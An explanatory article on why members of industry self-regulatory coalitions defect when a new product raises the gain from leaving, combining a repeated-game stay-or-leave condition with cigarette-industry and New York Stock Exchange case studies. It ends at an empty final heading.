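# Why industry self-regulatory coalitions break up when a member finds a new product

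## What holds an industry coalition together, and what a new product changes

In industry self-regulation, companies write and accept rules for themselves instead of waiting for a government to impose them. Such rules cover what an advertisement may claim, how to run a dangerous plant and, more recently, how to test AI systems. A company that has agreed to a common rule with its competitors may then find a profitable new product that the rule forbids. It can give up the product, leave the group, or try to get the rule changed.

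A coalition is a group of companies in one industry that accept a common rule, position or code. Its collective position is the rule or policy stance it adopts in their name. A member defects when it acts against that position, whether or not it resigns. Members sometimes defect because of a new product category, which is a line of business that did not exist, or was not open to them, when they agreed on the position. Lorillard, an American cigarette maker, dropped the limits of its industry's advertising code in 1966. The online betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel left the American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade body, in 2025 as they moved into prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

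### What each kind of body can do to a member that disobeys

Coalitions differ most in what happens to a member that refuses to comply. A trade association is a membership body that speaks and lobbies for an industry, and members can normally resign at will. It can reprimand a disobedient member and eventually expel it, but an expelled member loses only what the association provided. Barnett and King (2008) point out in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of the American chemical industry, that antitrust law often forbids industry bodies to control and punish their members. This is because a group of competitors that disciplines one of its own looks much like a cartel. Associations also go easy on members because they want to keep as many as they can.

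Companies in a standards body agree on technical or safety specifications, and each then chooses whether to follow them. The pressure to follow comes from the market, because a product that departs from the specification may not work with other companies' products, and buyers may refuse it. If following a specification brings no such advantage, a company can ignore it without consequence.

A self-regulatory organisation is also run by the industry, but it writes rules for its members and can punish breaches, usually under powers given or supervised by a government. Where the law makes membership a condition of doing business, expulsion puts a company out of its trade. This legal backstop keeps the company bound, or makes leaving costly, even if the company no longer likes the coalition.

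A shared commitment needs no organisation. Several companies publish the same promise or sign the same text, and nobody has the job of hearing complaints. A company that breaks its word faces criticism and the risk that the others drop the promise too.

An organisation's name is a poor guide to which of these it is, and one organisation can do two of the jobs. The American Chemistry Council is a trade association, but from 1990 it also required its members to take part in a safety and outreach code.

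### What members get for staying

Most of these bodies can do little to a member that leaves, so members must stay mainly because they benefit. One benefit is protection for their shared reputation. Customers, regulators and insurers often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one in the same industry, so they judge the whole industry, and one company's accident costs its rivals money. Barnett and King call this shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture or fishery that many people use and anyone can ruin. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, an executive at the rival oil company Amoco complained, "We were doing fine until Exxon spilled all that oil." Governments sometimes punish a whole industry for the same reason. The United States could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee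 for the clean-up.

Barnett and King measured how an accident at one company affected the share prices of others, among 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. For each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone, they compared the other companies' share prices over the next five days with what investors would have expected from the movement of the whole market. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, an average accident took about 0.3 per cent off the share price of other companies in the same line of chemicals. After Bhopal, the average loss was about 1.1 per cent. It became negligible after late 1989, when the chemical companies' trade association launched its Responsible Care code, under which companies inform their neighbours about risks and open their plants to visitors.

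Barnett and King tested whether alarm over Bhopal had simply worn off, and found that the time elapsed since the disaster added nothing significant to the explanation. They think the companies' talks with neighbours and officials repaired the industry's reputation, but they did not observe those talks. Their variables together account for only one or two per cent of the movement in share prices, since most of what moves a share price in any week has nothing to do with accidents elsewhere. The study is good evidence that a shared reputation exists and that a disaster makes it more fragile, but weaker evidence of how the code repaired it.

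Companies also stay in order to hold off legislation. Consumers must spend time and money to organise and demand a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that if companies restrain themselves enough beforehand, a law would bring consumers too little extra benefit to be worth the fight, and that this restraint costs the industry less than the law would have. They also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for that threat.

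*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments that support the same idea. Modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If outsiders are reassured mostly by unanimity, one departure can remove more than that member's share of the benefit, and a member that knows this can bargain by threatening to leave.

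The third benefit is greater political influence. An association spreads the cost of lobbyists and television advertisements over many companies, and it gives officials one message when they might otherwise hear several. Of the three benefits, this one depends most directly on members wanting the same thing, and a new product can suddenly end that agreement.

### Why companies can have the benefit without paying

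All three benefits share a weakness that the economist Mancur Olson made famous. Olson (2008), *Collective Action*, a dictionary entry that restates his 1965 argument, gives the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports of their crop. If the tariff passes, every farmer sells at the higher price, including those who never paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it, and one farmer's dues are unlikely to decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes the others pay, which economists call free riding. When enough farmers do this, nobody lobbies for the tariff.

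Olson gives two conditions, either of which can make cooperation possible. The first is a small number of members. In an industry with two large companies, each gets half of whatever its lobbying wins, which may be reason enough to lobby. With ten equal companies, each gets a tenth, and the incentive shrinks with every additional member. The second condition is what he calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a company or person has contributed. For example, American farm organisations collected dues out of the rebates that their associated cooperatives and insurers paid to farmers, and professional associations offer their members certification, referrals and insurance.

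Where members differ in size, Olson expects what he calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". The member with the most at stake provides as much of the common benefit as suits it, and the smaller members, who already receive that benefit, contribute little or nothing. A new product is therefore a greater threat to a coalition when the largest member discovers it, because that member has probably been providing most of the common benefit.

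The chemical industry does not fit this argument neatly. Barnett and King found that after 1989 an accident at a company in the association did less damage to the rest of the industry, but also that members were no better shielded from other companies' accidents than non-members. Chemical companies could get this protection without joining, yet members stayed. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, followed the industry over ten years to test whether companies took part for a reward that only participants receive or to preserve an institution that benefits everyone. The data favoured the second explanation. But King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, a study of the same code, concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join and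 then behave as they like.

One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that a large company considers the chance that its exit will make the coalition collapse. Its expected loss from leaving is then the value of the benefits that only members receive, plus the value of the general benefit multiplied by that chance. Suppose a company gets 1 a year from services to members and 10 a year from the industry's good name, and thinks its exit would bring the coalition down one time in ten. It would then expect to lose 2 a year by leaving.

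### The stay-or-leave condition

Whether 2 a year is enough depends on what the company gains by going and how much it cares about later years. Economists who study repeated dealings put the three together. Let D be the one-off gain from defecting, V the value of cooperation that the company loses in each later period, and δ (delta) the weight that it puts on the next period, between 0 and 1. A loss of V next year then counts for δV today, the year after for δ²V, and so on. The sum of that endless series is δV/(1−δ), and the member stays if

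D ≤ δV/(1−δ).

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses a condition of this form to explain how competitors can keep prices high with no spoken agreement. In its simplest case, two companies share a profit equally. Either can undercut the other and take the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves both with nothing. D and V are then both half the profit, and the high price survives if δ is at least 1/2. With three companies the threshold rises to 2/3, because each gains more by undercutting and loses less in the price war. For a company that can borrow freely and faces no risk, δ is 1/(1+R), where R is the interest rate, so a δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent a period.

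For a coalition member with D = 10, V = 2 (in millions of dollars, say) and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18. Breaking the rule would bring in 10 and cost 18, so the member stays. Now it develops a product that the rule forbids, and being first on the market raises D to 30. The coalition and its benefits haven't changed, but the member leaves because 30 is more than 18.

A product that earns steadily is more dangerous to the coalition than one that pays once. Suppose D is still 10, but the company would make an extra 1.5 every period from the new business after leaving. This offsets part of the 2 it gives up each period, so V falls to 0.5 and the right side to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 4.5. The original gain of 10, which was too small to make it leave before, is now enough. In this example, a one-off gain has to rise by more than 8 to make the member leave, while a lasting gain of about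 0.9 a period is enough.

Patience normally holds such arrangements together, because a company that cares about the future does not want to lose V. A lasting outside gain weakens that effect and can reverse it. If the new business brings in more than 2 a period, V becomes negative. No value of δ will then keep the member in, and the more weight it puts on the future, the more it gains by leaving.

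Two results from Ivaldi and colleagues' report apply to the same calculation. If there is some chance in each period that an innovation will wipe out the present arrangement, companies discount the future more heavily. A one-in-ten chance cuts the effective δ from 0.9 to 0.81. Growth in the value of cooperation has the opposite effect, and growth of 5 per cent a period raises the effective δ from 0.9 to 0.945. In the table, D and V are as in the examples above.

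| Situation | D | V | Effective δ | δV/(1−δ) | The member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new product | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 18 | stays |
| New product with a large one-off gain | 30 | 2 | 0.9 | 18 | leaves |
| New product earning 1.5 a period outside | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | leaves |
| No new product, but a one-in-ten chance each period that an innovation ends the arrangement | 10 | 2 | 0.81 | 8.5 | leaves |
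| Large one-off gain, but cooperation grows in value by 5 per cent a period | 30 | 2 | 0.945 | 34.4 | stays |

The fourth row describes a problem for coalitions in fast-moving industries. A member leaves before anyone has found a forbidden product, because it doubts that cooperation will last long enough to make its restraint worthwhile.

If the company must pay a single penalty F for leaving, it stays as long as D ≤ F + δV/(1−δ). For the company to stay, F must be at least 12 with the one-off gain of 30, and at least 5.5 with the lasting gain of 1.5 a period. If the product earned 3 a period, F would have to be at least 19, and higher still if the product did better. Losing a licence or an insurance policy hurts the company every year, so it adds to V and is a better match than a single penalty for a gain that also comes every year.

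### Booms, and how far the comparison with cartels goes

The closest problem in economics is how companies that quietly cooperate to keep prices high behave as demand rises and falls. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) argued that this cooperation is more likely to break down in a boom than in a slump, even though companies are short of money in a slump.

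In their model, which Rotemberg and Saloner first set out in a 1984 working paper, a fixed number of identical companies observe demand and then set their prices. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for that period, and from then on all of them sell at cost forever. Demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next, so the punishment is equally large whether demand today is good or bad, while the gain from cheating grows with today's demand. Above a certain level of demand, the gain exceeds the punishment and the companies cannot sustain the monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate the effect in a simple version of the model. If demand is half above its average in good periods and half below it in bad ones, the minimum δ that two companies need to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

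In good times, the companies lower the price just far enough that cheating stops being worthwhile. Nobody defects, and the punishment never takes place. The companies keep the cartel together during a boom by requiring less restraint from each member.

Rotemberg and Saloner saw this pattern in American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices, which tended to fall when demand was strong. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later test across manufacturing industries, partly supports them. It found little evidence of price wars in concentrated industries in either booms or recessions, but prices in industries with high profit margins did move more strongly against the business cycle, as the model predicts.

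A new product strains a coalition more than a boom does, because it tempts only one member and no later slump restores the balance. Ivaldi and colleagues reach a related result for companies with unequal costs. The lower-cost producer has less to fear from a price war and is harder to hold to an agreement, so cooperation is easier among companies with similar costs. A new product creates a similar inequality between its owner and the other members.

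An industry coalition has less power than a cartel to punish a defector. Cartel members can cut their own prices, which ends the high price for everyone, including the cheat. A coalition that protects a reputation or holds off a law has no equivalent response, because a company that leaves still benefits from the industry's good name. V is therefore smaller than the total benefit of cooperation would suggest, and in a large coalition it may be close to zero. The remaining members can abandon the rule in response, but that hurts them too and may be what the defector wanted.

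Secrecy also matters less than it does in a cartel. Much of cartel theory is about how to catch a member that secretly gives discounts. A company that launches a product its industry forbids usually advertises it, so the hard part is responding to the breach.

A cartel can relax its agreement by lowering its price slightly, but a self-regulatory coalition can only sometimes relax its rule. It can loosen a limit on advertising claims a little, but a ban on an entire line of business is hard to enforce partially, and members who have no use for the new product may prefer losing a member to losing the rule. Coalitions with numerical limits should therefore adapt more easily than those with prohibitions.

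### Companies that lobby alone

A member that leaves loses its share of the coalition's common voice, but this matters less to the many companies that can make themselves heard alone. In *Political Cleavages within Industry*, Kim (2017) found that much of the variation in US tariff rates is between products within the same industry, whereas political economists usually explain tariffs by differences between industries, such as steel and aircraft.

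Kim's explanation is based on product differentiation, the degree to which buyers see competing goods as different. When all exporters sell the same commodity, a company that lobbies for freer trade also benefits its rivals, so they can free ride, as Olson described. When each sells something distinctive, the lobbying company keeps most of the gain and has reason to lobby alone. Domestic producers also oppose the lobbying less, because they do not expect their customers to switch to the imports.

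To test this, Kim used reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 to compare the lobbying of publicly traded American manufacturers with their productivity, exports and products. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially when their products were well differentiated, and highly differentiated products carried lower tariffs. This evidence shows an association between companies' characteristics and their lobbying on trade policy, but Kim did not track whether companies left their trade associations. Still, the mechanism applies readily to a new product category, which is the extreme case of differentiation because only one or two companies sell the product at first. Those companies have a private reason to change the law, they need not share the gains, and the association's collective position may be their main obstacle.

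### What the condition leaves open

The stay-or-leave condition identifies when a coalition will come under strain, but it is much less useful for working out what happens next. Its quantities are a company's own estimates, which outsiders can seldom check beforehand, so any departure can be explained afterward by saying that D must have been large. The condition is useful mainly for comparing cases, in which an observer can look for a lasting outside gain, a benefit that non-members also enjoy, and the absence of an annual cost of exit.

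The formula also doesn't predict which member will leave. A large company gains more from the common benefit, but it is better able to manage without it. And the formula leaves out the possibility that a member of a weak coalition will stay, break the rule and keep the benefits, which may be better for the company than either complying or leaving.

It is also uncertain what will happen to the rule after one member defects. The others may keep it, follow the defector, or rewrite it to bring the defector back. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in the theory of collusion, which identifies many possible outcomes for an industry but offers little help in predicting which one will emerge. If the members rewrite the rule early enough, nobody leaves, and the case won't appear in a list of resignations.

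## Cigarettes: Lorillard drops the advertising code's limits, 1966

In the early 1950s medical studies began to link smoking to lung cancer, and many smokers wanted cigarettes with less tar, the sticky residue of tobacco smoke. A manufacturer could win those smokers by advertising less tar than its rivals, but every such advertisement reminded people that cigarettes were dangerous. In 1953 and 1954, when advertisements focused heavily on health, cigarette sales fell by 2.8 per cent and then 6.1 per cent.

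In *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, Calfee (1985), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices advertising, explains why companies ran such advertisements anyway. A company that frightens smokers bears only part of the loss, because the fear hurts all brands, but it keeps every customer who switches to its own. Small companies therefore have more to gain from health claims than large ones. Lorillard was one of the six big American manufacturers but smaller than the two leaders, R.J. Reynolds and American Tobacco, and it had made such claims before. In 1942 *Reader's Digest* published tar and nicotine figures to show that the main brands hardly differed. Lorillard's Old Gold came out lowest by a tiny margin, and the company advertised the result. The FTC sued and won, and in 1959 a court held Lorillard in contempt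 for advertising Old Gold's tar again.

### The tar derby and the 1960 agreement

In 1955 the FTC issued advertising guides that required scientific proof for any claim about tar, and the claims mostly stopped. They came back in the summer of 1957, when *Reader's Digest* printed new figures and praised Kent, Lorillard's filter brand. According to a 1980 industry document quoted in *Marketing Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (Pollay and Dewhirst, 2001), Kent's sales rose from 300 million to 3 billion a month within 90 days. Other companies changed their cigarettes and advertised the new numbers, in a contest the trade called the "tar derby". Marlboro went from 34 milligrams of tar in 1957 to 19 in 1961. By one estimate Calfee cites, the nicotine in an average cigarette fell by about 40 per cent between 1955 and 1959. Reynolds and American, which had the most to lose if smokers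 became frightened, kept tar out of their advertisements.

Late in 1959 the FTC told each manufacturer that the tar derby should end. It would now treat any mention of low tar as a claim that the cigarette was healthier, and would want proof of the health benefit as well as the tar figure. Proving the benefit would have taken years of medical studies. In February 1960 the FTC announced that the whole industry had agreed to drop tar and nicotine claims.

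The FTC's chairman said the agreement would put no company at a disadvantage because all had accepted it, but the trade expected otherwise. Brown & Williamson and Liggett & Myers had just launched low-tar brands and could no longer mention low tar, their one selling point, while Reynolds and American had nothing to change. Calfee quotes one advertising man who compared this to inventing an improved mousetrap and being forbidden to mention mice or traps.

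Sources disagree about whether the agreement helped smokers. *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, by FTC staff member Peeler, describes the derby as a mass of inconsistent claims that gave smokers no meaningful way to compare brands. Calfee replies that the magazines and manufacturers used well-established laboratory methods, and that cigarettes stopped improving once companies could not advertise an improvement. Kent's record supports Calfee's second point. Lorillard launched the brand late in 1952, and by 1955 its tar had risen sixfold. It rose further under the 1955 guides, fell when Lorillard improved the filter in 1957, and rose again after the 1960 agreement, from 14 milligrams in 1961 to 19 in 1966.

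### The 1964 code

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed requiring health warnings on packs and in advertisements. That spring nine manufacturers announced the Cigarette Advertising Code, which Time called "a clear attempt to forestall" the FTC's controls. They had first confirmed that the Justice Department would not prosecute them under antitrust law for acting together. They hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey with no stake in the business, to administer the code.

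On paper, Meyner had more power than the heads of most trade associations. The code, reprinted in Pontius's master's thesis *Decision and Aftermath* (1966), required companies to submit every advertisement to him before using it, and his decision was final. He could charge a violator up to $100,000 for each breach and publish the fact. The code banned advertising in student newspapers and comic books, free samples on campuses, endorsements by athletes, and models who were or looked younger than 25.

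Only Meyner could bring a claim under the code, so a company that lost sales to a rival's forbidden advertisement had no remedy of its own. The payments applied to companies "subject to this Code", and the code's five articles set no notice period or charge for leaving. In practice, a company could avoid the $100,000 by resigning first.

The code allowed some tar and nicotine claims, although writers at the time described it as a ban on them. It prohibited any claim to have reduced an ingredient of the smoke, such as "less tar". A company could state an amount if it used a recognised method of measurement and Meyner found the figure significant for health, accepted a disclaimer in the advertisement, or decided that no disclaimer was necessary. American Tobacco had printed tar and nicotine figures on packs of Carlton, a very low-tar brand that it introduced just before the Surgeon General's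 report, but it removed them before the code took effect in January 1965. Lorillard had to stop using "Micronite", the name of Kent's filter, because the code also prohibited names that suggested an unusually effective filter.

In July 1965 Congress gave the companies much of what they wanted. It required a warning on packs but barred the FTC from making rules about cigarette advertising for four years. After that, a company that left the code was less likely to bring on the regulation the code was meant to prevent, since the FTC could not impose it before July 1969.

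### The FTC reverses itself, and Lorillard leaves

By early 1966 the American Cancer Society and the Public Health Service were advising people who could not stop smoking to switch to low-tar brands. On 25 March the FTC wrote to the manufacturers that stating tar and nicotine content factually, without any health claim, would no longer break the law. In 1960 it had reasoned that smokers would read a tar figure as a promise about health. It now dropped that reasoning, although it justified the new policy by saying that smokers should have as much information as possible about the risks.

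Lorillard left within days, but accounts differ on how much of the code it rejected. *Time* reported that the company would ignore the restrictions on claims of low tar and nicotine, which could mean that it still accepted the rest. On 31 March the trade paper *Advertising Age* reported that Lorillard had resigned from the code earlier that week, in a passage that Pontius reprints. Calfee, drawing on magazine reports from that spring, writes that Lorillard told Meyner it no longer considered itself bound by the code. A full resignation is likelier, because the trade paper was closest to the event and used the plainest word. *Time*'s version is compatible with this, since the limits on tar claims were the part Lorillard had a reason to escape.

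Meyner refused to follow the FTC. He argued that no adequate scientific data showed that any particular amount of tar mattered for health, which had been the FTC's own position until that month. He quickly obtained promises from the other eight companies to stay with the code. But at the beginning of May, about five weeks after Lorillard left, American Tobacco brought out Carlton in a new pack with the tar and nicotine figures on the label, and advertised the figures in newspapers. American was the second-largest manufacturer and had kept out of the 1950s tar derby. It was also losing market share, and its new managers were relying on a series of new brands, some of them low in tar. Calfee's point about small companies therefore explains why Lorillard left first, but not why American followed.

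### Whether the cause was True or Kent

In April Lorillard announced True, a cigarette with a new "aerated" filter that let in air to dilute the smoke. *Time* noted that the company was in such a hurry that it had not test-marketed the brand. Until then, *Time* wrote, everyone had assumed that Lorillard broke with the code because it was tired of watching Kent's sales sag.

Kent probably did matter. Calfee also reports that the brand had been suffering under the restrictions, which would have given Lorillard less reason to protect a rule that kept it from talking about tar. But publishing tar figures would have done little for Kent. At 19 milligrams, it had as much tar as Marlboro had had five years earlier, and disclosing that figure would have undone its reputation as the low-tar choice. Lorillard could have strengthened Kent's filter again, as it had in 1957. According to the 1980 document,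 it decided against this and "put out True" instead.

The timing also counts against Kent's decline as a sufficient explanation, because the decline began before the last week of March, when the FTC changed its policy. Lorillard was presumably also working on True while the code still bound it, since it could not easily have designed and manufactured a cigarette in the two weeks or so between its resignation and the announcement. In terms of the stay-or-leave condition, True raised what Lorillard could gain by leaving, and the FTC's letter lowered what it could lose, because the regulator now encouraged advertisements that would previously have brought a lawsuit. The new product explains Lorillard's defection only in combination with the FTC having already abandoned the rule.

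### How law replaced the code

The rest of the code, including its limits on youth advertising, stayed in force for the remaining companies. Those limits may not have achieved much. Pontius, who had worked in advertising, compared cigarette advertisements from 1950 to 1965 and concluded that most manufacturers had carried their old themes into advertisements that Meyner approved. This was one man's reading, completed little more than a year after the code took effect, but Sherman (2021), in *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media*, also describes the limits as hard to interpret and enforce.

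The industry later adopted Lorillard's position on tar figures, which the companies had agreed in 1964 to keep out of their advertisements. In 1967 the FTC began testing cigarettes on a smoking machine and publishing the results. In 1970 it proposed requiring companies to print those results in all advertisements, but suspended the proposal when five major manufacturers and three small ones agreed to do so voluntarily. American Tobacco did not sign but accepted the same duty in a 1971 settlement with the FTC.

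A new product strained the second agreement too. In 1981 Brown & Williamson introduced Barclay, whose filter had air channels that stayed open in the FTC's testing machine, and it scored 1 milligram of tar. Competitors complained that smokers' lips crushed the channels shut. The FTC withdrew the rating, estimated the true figure at between 3 and 7 milligrams, and went to court when Brown & Williamson kept advertising the old one. It won an injunction in 1983. The 1970 agreement was no more legally binding than Meyner's code had been, but the FTC could sue under the general law on deceptive advertising, which applied to Brown & Williamson whether or not it stayed in the agreement.

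The bar on FTC rules was due to expire in July 1969. That February the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, said it would propose a ban on cigarette commercials on television and radio once the bar expired. In July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the manufacturers that they were ready to stop advertising on the air by the end of the year if broadcasters cooperated. The broadcasters, who earned $225 million a year from cigarette advertising, had wanted three years to phase the commercials out. The manufacturers also asked for antitrust protection, in case the broadcasters sued them for acting together. Congress banned the commercials in an act that President Nixon signed on 1 April 1970, and they ended at the start of 1971.

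The date Meyner's code lapsed is unclear, but the 1970 act regulated the most important area the code had covered, and it bound every company. Many in the industry did not mind. Sherman reports a common belief among manufacturers that advertising moved smokers between brands without creating many new ones. If so, a ban on everyone would save a great deal of money and freeze market shares. The companies turned at once to the kinds of promotion the act still allowed. Cigarette advertising pages in consumer magazines more than doubled within a month, and Liggett & Myers, Philip Morris and Reynolds put their brand names on televised motor races.

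### What low-tar cigarettes did for smokers

The case for publishing tar figures looked sound in 1966, when the Public Health Service said that the evidence "strongly suggests" that lower tar meant less harm. Later research undermined the figures. Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, and many who switch to a weaker cigarette make up the difference by inhaling more deeply, taking more puffs or smoking more cigarettes. They may also cover the air holes in the filter with their lips or fingers, which the testing machine does not do. One study that Calfee reviewed in 1985 found that blocking the holes could raise tar and nicotine by 59 to 293 per cent. In another, a sevenfold difference in official nicotine ratings corresponded to only a 30 to 40 per cent difference in what smokers took in.

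True had the type of filter most prone to this problem. In 1977 Lorillard asked the FTC to insert cigarettes less deeply into its machine where the normal depth would cover some of the holes, which would have lowered those brands' ratings. None of the six other companies that commented supported the idea, and the FTC kept its method. Meanwhile, an advertisement for True showed a woman who had decided, considering all she had heard, to "either quit or smoke True", according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Ban on Deceptive Cigarette Labels*. An internal Philip Morris study had stated in 1966 that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration."

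The evidence was mixed for a time. In the 1980s the FTC kept its test partly because lung cancer deaths seemed to have fallen in a way that declining tar might explain. In 2008 it voted 4-0 to withdraw the 1966 guidance, citing a scientific consensus that the machine measurements are a poor guide to what smokers inhale. It also found that the figures were likely to mislead people into expecting proportionately less tar from a lower-rated cigarette.

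Meyner objected that nobody had shown the tar and nicotine numbers to matter for health, and later evidence has supported him more than the FTC's change of mind. His employers had a commercial reason to agree with him, and none of them could have known in 1966 how smokers would compensate. When Lorillard defected, it had the support of the FTC, the cancer charity and the best science of the time, but its new cigarette protected smokers much less than its rating implied.

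### Philip Morris and federal regulation

About three decades later, the largest manufacturer broke with the rest of the industry on a different issue. In the late 1990s the tobacco industry was fighting in court to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and food, from regulating tobacco as well. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, then came out in favour of FDA regulation, while its main competitors opposed it. In 2004 the House of Representatives rejected a bill that the company supported, and sponsors reintroduced it in both houses in March 2005.

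McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used internal documents made public through litigation to show that Philip Morris's support for regulation was part of a wider effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. As a regulated business, it could present itself as a reasonable manufacturer of a risky product. McDaniel and Malone warned that regulation might also protect the company in court and lead the public to think its cigarettes were becoming safer. In Philip Morris's own market research, 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *study shows philip morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005), a university statement on the research.

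Planned products also played a part. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*, a study of documents from the same litigation, describes a 1999 internal Philip Morris presentation on the prospect of regulation around the world. It listed "harm reduction", meaning tobacco products that would injure smokers less, as a "critical regulatory issue". Nobody had settled which components of smoke mattered most or how to measure reduced harm, and according to the presentation, working out the answers with regulators was desirable. Philip Morris then prepared to influence an expert committee that the FDA had commissioned to study such products.

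Philip Morris's commercial reason resembles Lorillard's in 1966. A company cannot easily sell a cigarette as less harmful on its own word, and an official standard would put a government agency behind the claim. But Lorillard had a finished product and left the code within days of the regulator's decision, whereas Philip Morris had plans and tried to obtain the decision first. The documents show what Philip Morris's managers hoped for, but not how much the new products mattered compared with the company's reputation and its lawsuits. McDaniel and Malone treat reputation as the main reason.

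Competitors had reason to suspect that the rules would suit the market leader. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*, an article by a watchdog group hostile to the company, argued that the proposed law contained many and probably most of the measures Philip Morris preferred. Limits on advertising also tend to hurt an established leader least, because smaller brands need advertising to take its customers. Manufacturers had similarly expected the broadcast ban to freeze market shares. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, and the law also covered the companies that had opposed it.

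## Stockbroking: a firm defies the New York Stock Exchange, and how brokers are bound today

In the 1960s the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was a private association. Each member had bought one of its 1,366 "seats", and only members could trade on its floor. A brokerage became a member firm when one of its partners or officers held a seat. The members wrote the exchange's constitution, chose its governors and could expel a firm that broke the rules. The exchange also had a legal standing that Meyner's cigarette code lacked, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, and to discipline its members.

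The exchange fixed the minimum commission on every trade. Until December 1968 large orders earned no discount, so the commission on 10,000 shares was a hundred times the commission on 100, although the bigger order took little more work. The exchange also barred member firms, which could be partnerships or private corporations, from selling their own shares to the public. According to getAbstract's summary of an article by the former investment banker William Cohan, this let the exchange approve every stockholder of every member firm. It could not have done so if the shares were publicly traded.

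### Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette files to go public, 1969

William Donaldson and two friends from business school, Dan Lufkin and Richard Jenrette, founded Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ) in 1959. They wrote detailed research for pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions, which paid for it by sending DLJ their trades. Members of the exchange could not charge less than its fixed commission, so they competed through services such as research. The fixed rate also made large orders very profitable. DLJ therefore owed much of its growth to the exchange's fixed commissions.

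Trading for institutions also took capital. When a pension fund wanted to sell a large block of shares and there were too few buyers, its broker often bought the remaining shares and held them until it could resell them. Most firms relied on money from their partners, who withdrew it when they retired. Some of this capital consisted of securities (SEC, 1971), so it shrank when share prices fell. In 1968 heavy trading overwhelmed the clerks who processed paper share certificates, so firms also needed money for staff and computers.

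On 22 May 1969 DLJ filed with the SEC to sell shares to the public. The sale would break the exchange's rule, and DLJ faced expulsion if it went ahead. DLJ made clear that it would give up its membership if the rule stayed. Neither side carried out its threat. In March 1970 the exchange agreed to let the public own member firms, and in April DLJ sold its shares for about $12 million. It was the first NYSE firm to do so, according to a tribute to Donaldson in the magazine Financial History (2025). Merrill Lynch, the largest American broker, followed in 1971.

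### Why the exchange gave way

Leaving the exchange would have cost DLJ money every year, because a member kept the whole commission on a trade there, whereas an outsider had to pay a member to carry it out. But institutions were already trading NYSE-listed shares through dealers outside the exchange and on smaller regional exchanges. DLJ could have followed its customers there, and the exchange would have lost both the firm and those customers' orders.

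Other members were short of capital too. On 21 April 1970, the month of DLJ's offering, exchange officials met the SEC to discuss firms in financial trouble. According to a record kept by the SEC Historical Society (1970), Robert Haack, the exchange's president, said that if the exchange had read one of its rules literally, "we probably would have had half of Wall Street out of business." The exchange was stretching its own rules to keep weak members alive, so it had little reason to expel a healthy one for raising money.

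DLJ's choice of a public offering also helped the exchange. An American company must register such an offering before it sells any shares, so the exchange learned of the planned breach about eleven months before it could happen, whereas Lorillard gave the other cigarette companies only a few days' notice. The exchange had time to change the rule before anyone broke it. It kept DLJ as a member and retained its disciplinary powers and its fixed commissions, which the SEC abolished in 1975.

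It is harder to judge how much DLJ's threat mattered. Merrill Lynch's offering a year later suggests that the rule was already hurting the biggest members more than it helped them, and that the exchange might have dropped it anyway. DLJ at least determined when the rule changed. The case shows that a valuable member can force a rule change when many other members also stand to gain, but it is weak evidence that one firm could do so against the interests of the rest.

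The exchange then had to find another way to control who stood behind a member firm. In April 1972 its chairman and president sent members a draft amendment (DeNunzio and Haack, 1972). Under it, the board could approve a corporation only if every director owned voting stock in it, most directors were members or "allied members" (a category for other partners and officers under the exchange's authority), and at least one was a full member. Such conditions apply to the people who run a firm, not to its ordinary shareholders. DLJ benefited from the change, and by 1996 it had 5,900 employees and operating revenues of $2.76 billion, according to the company history *Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, Inc*.

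### Why brokers cannot leave today

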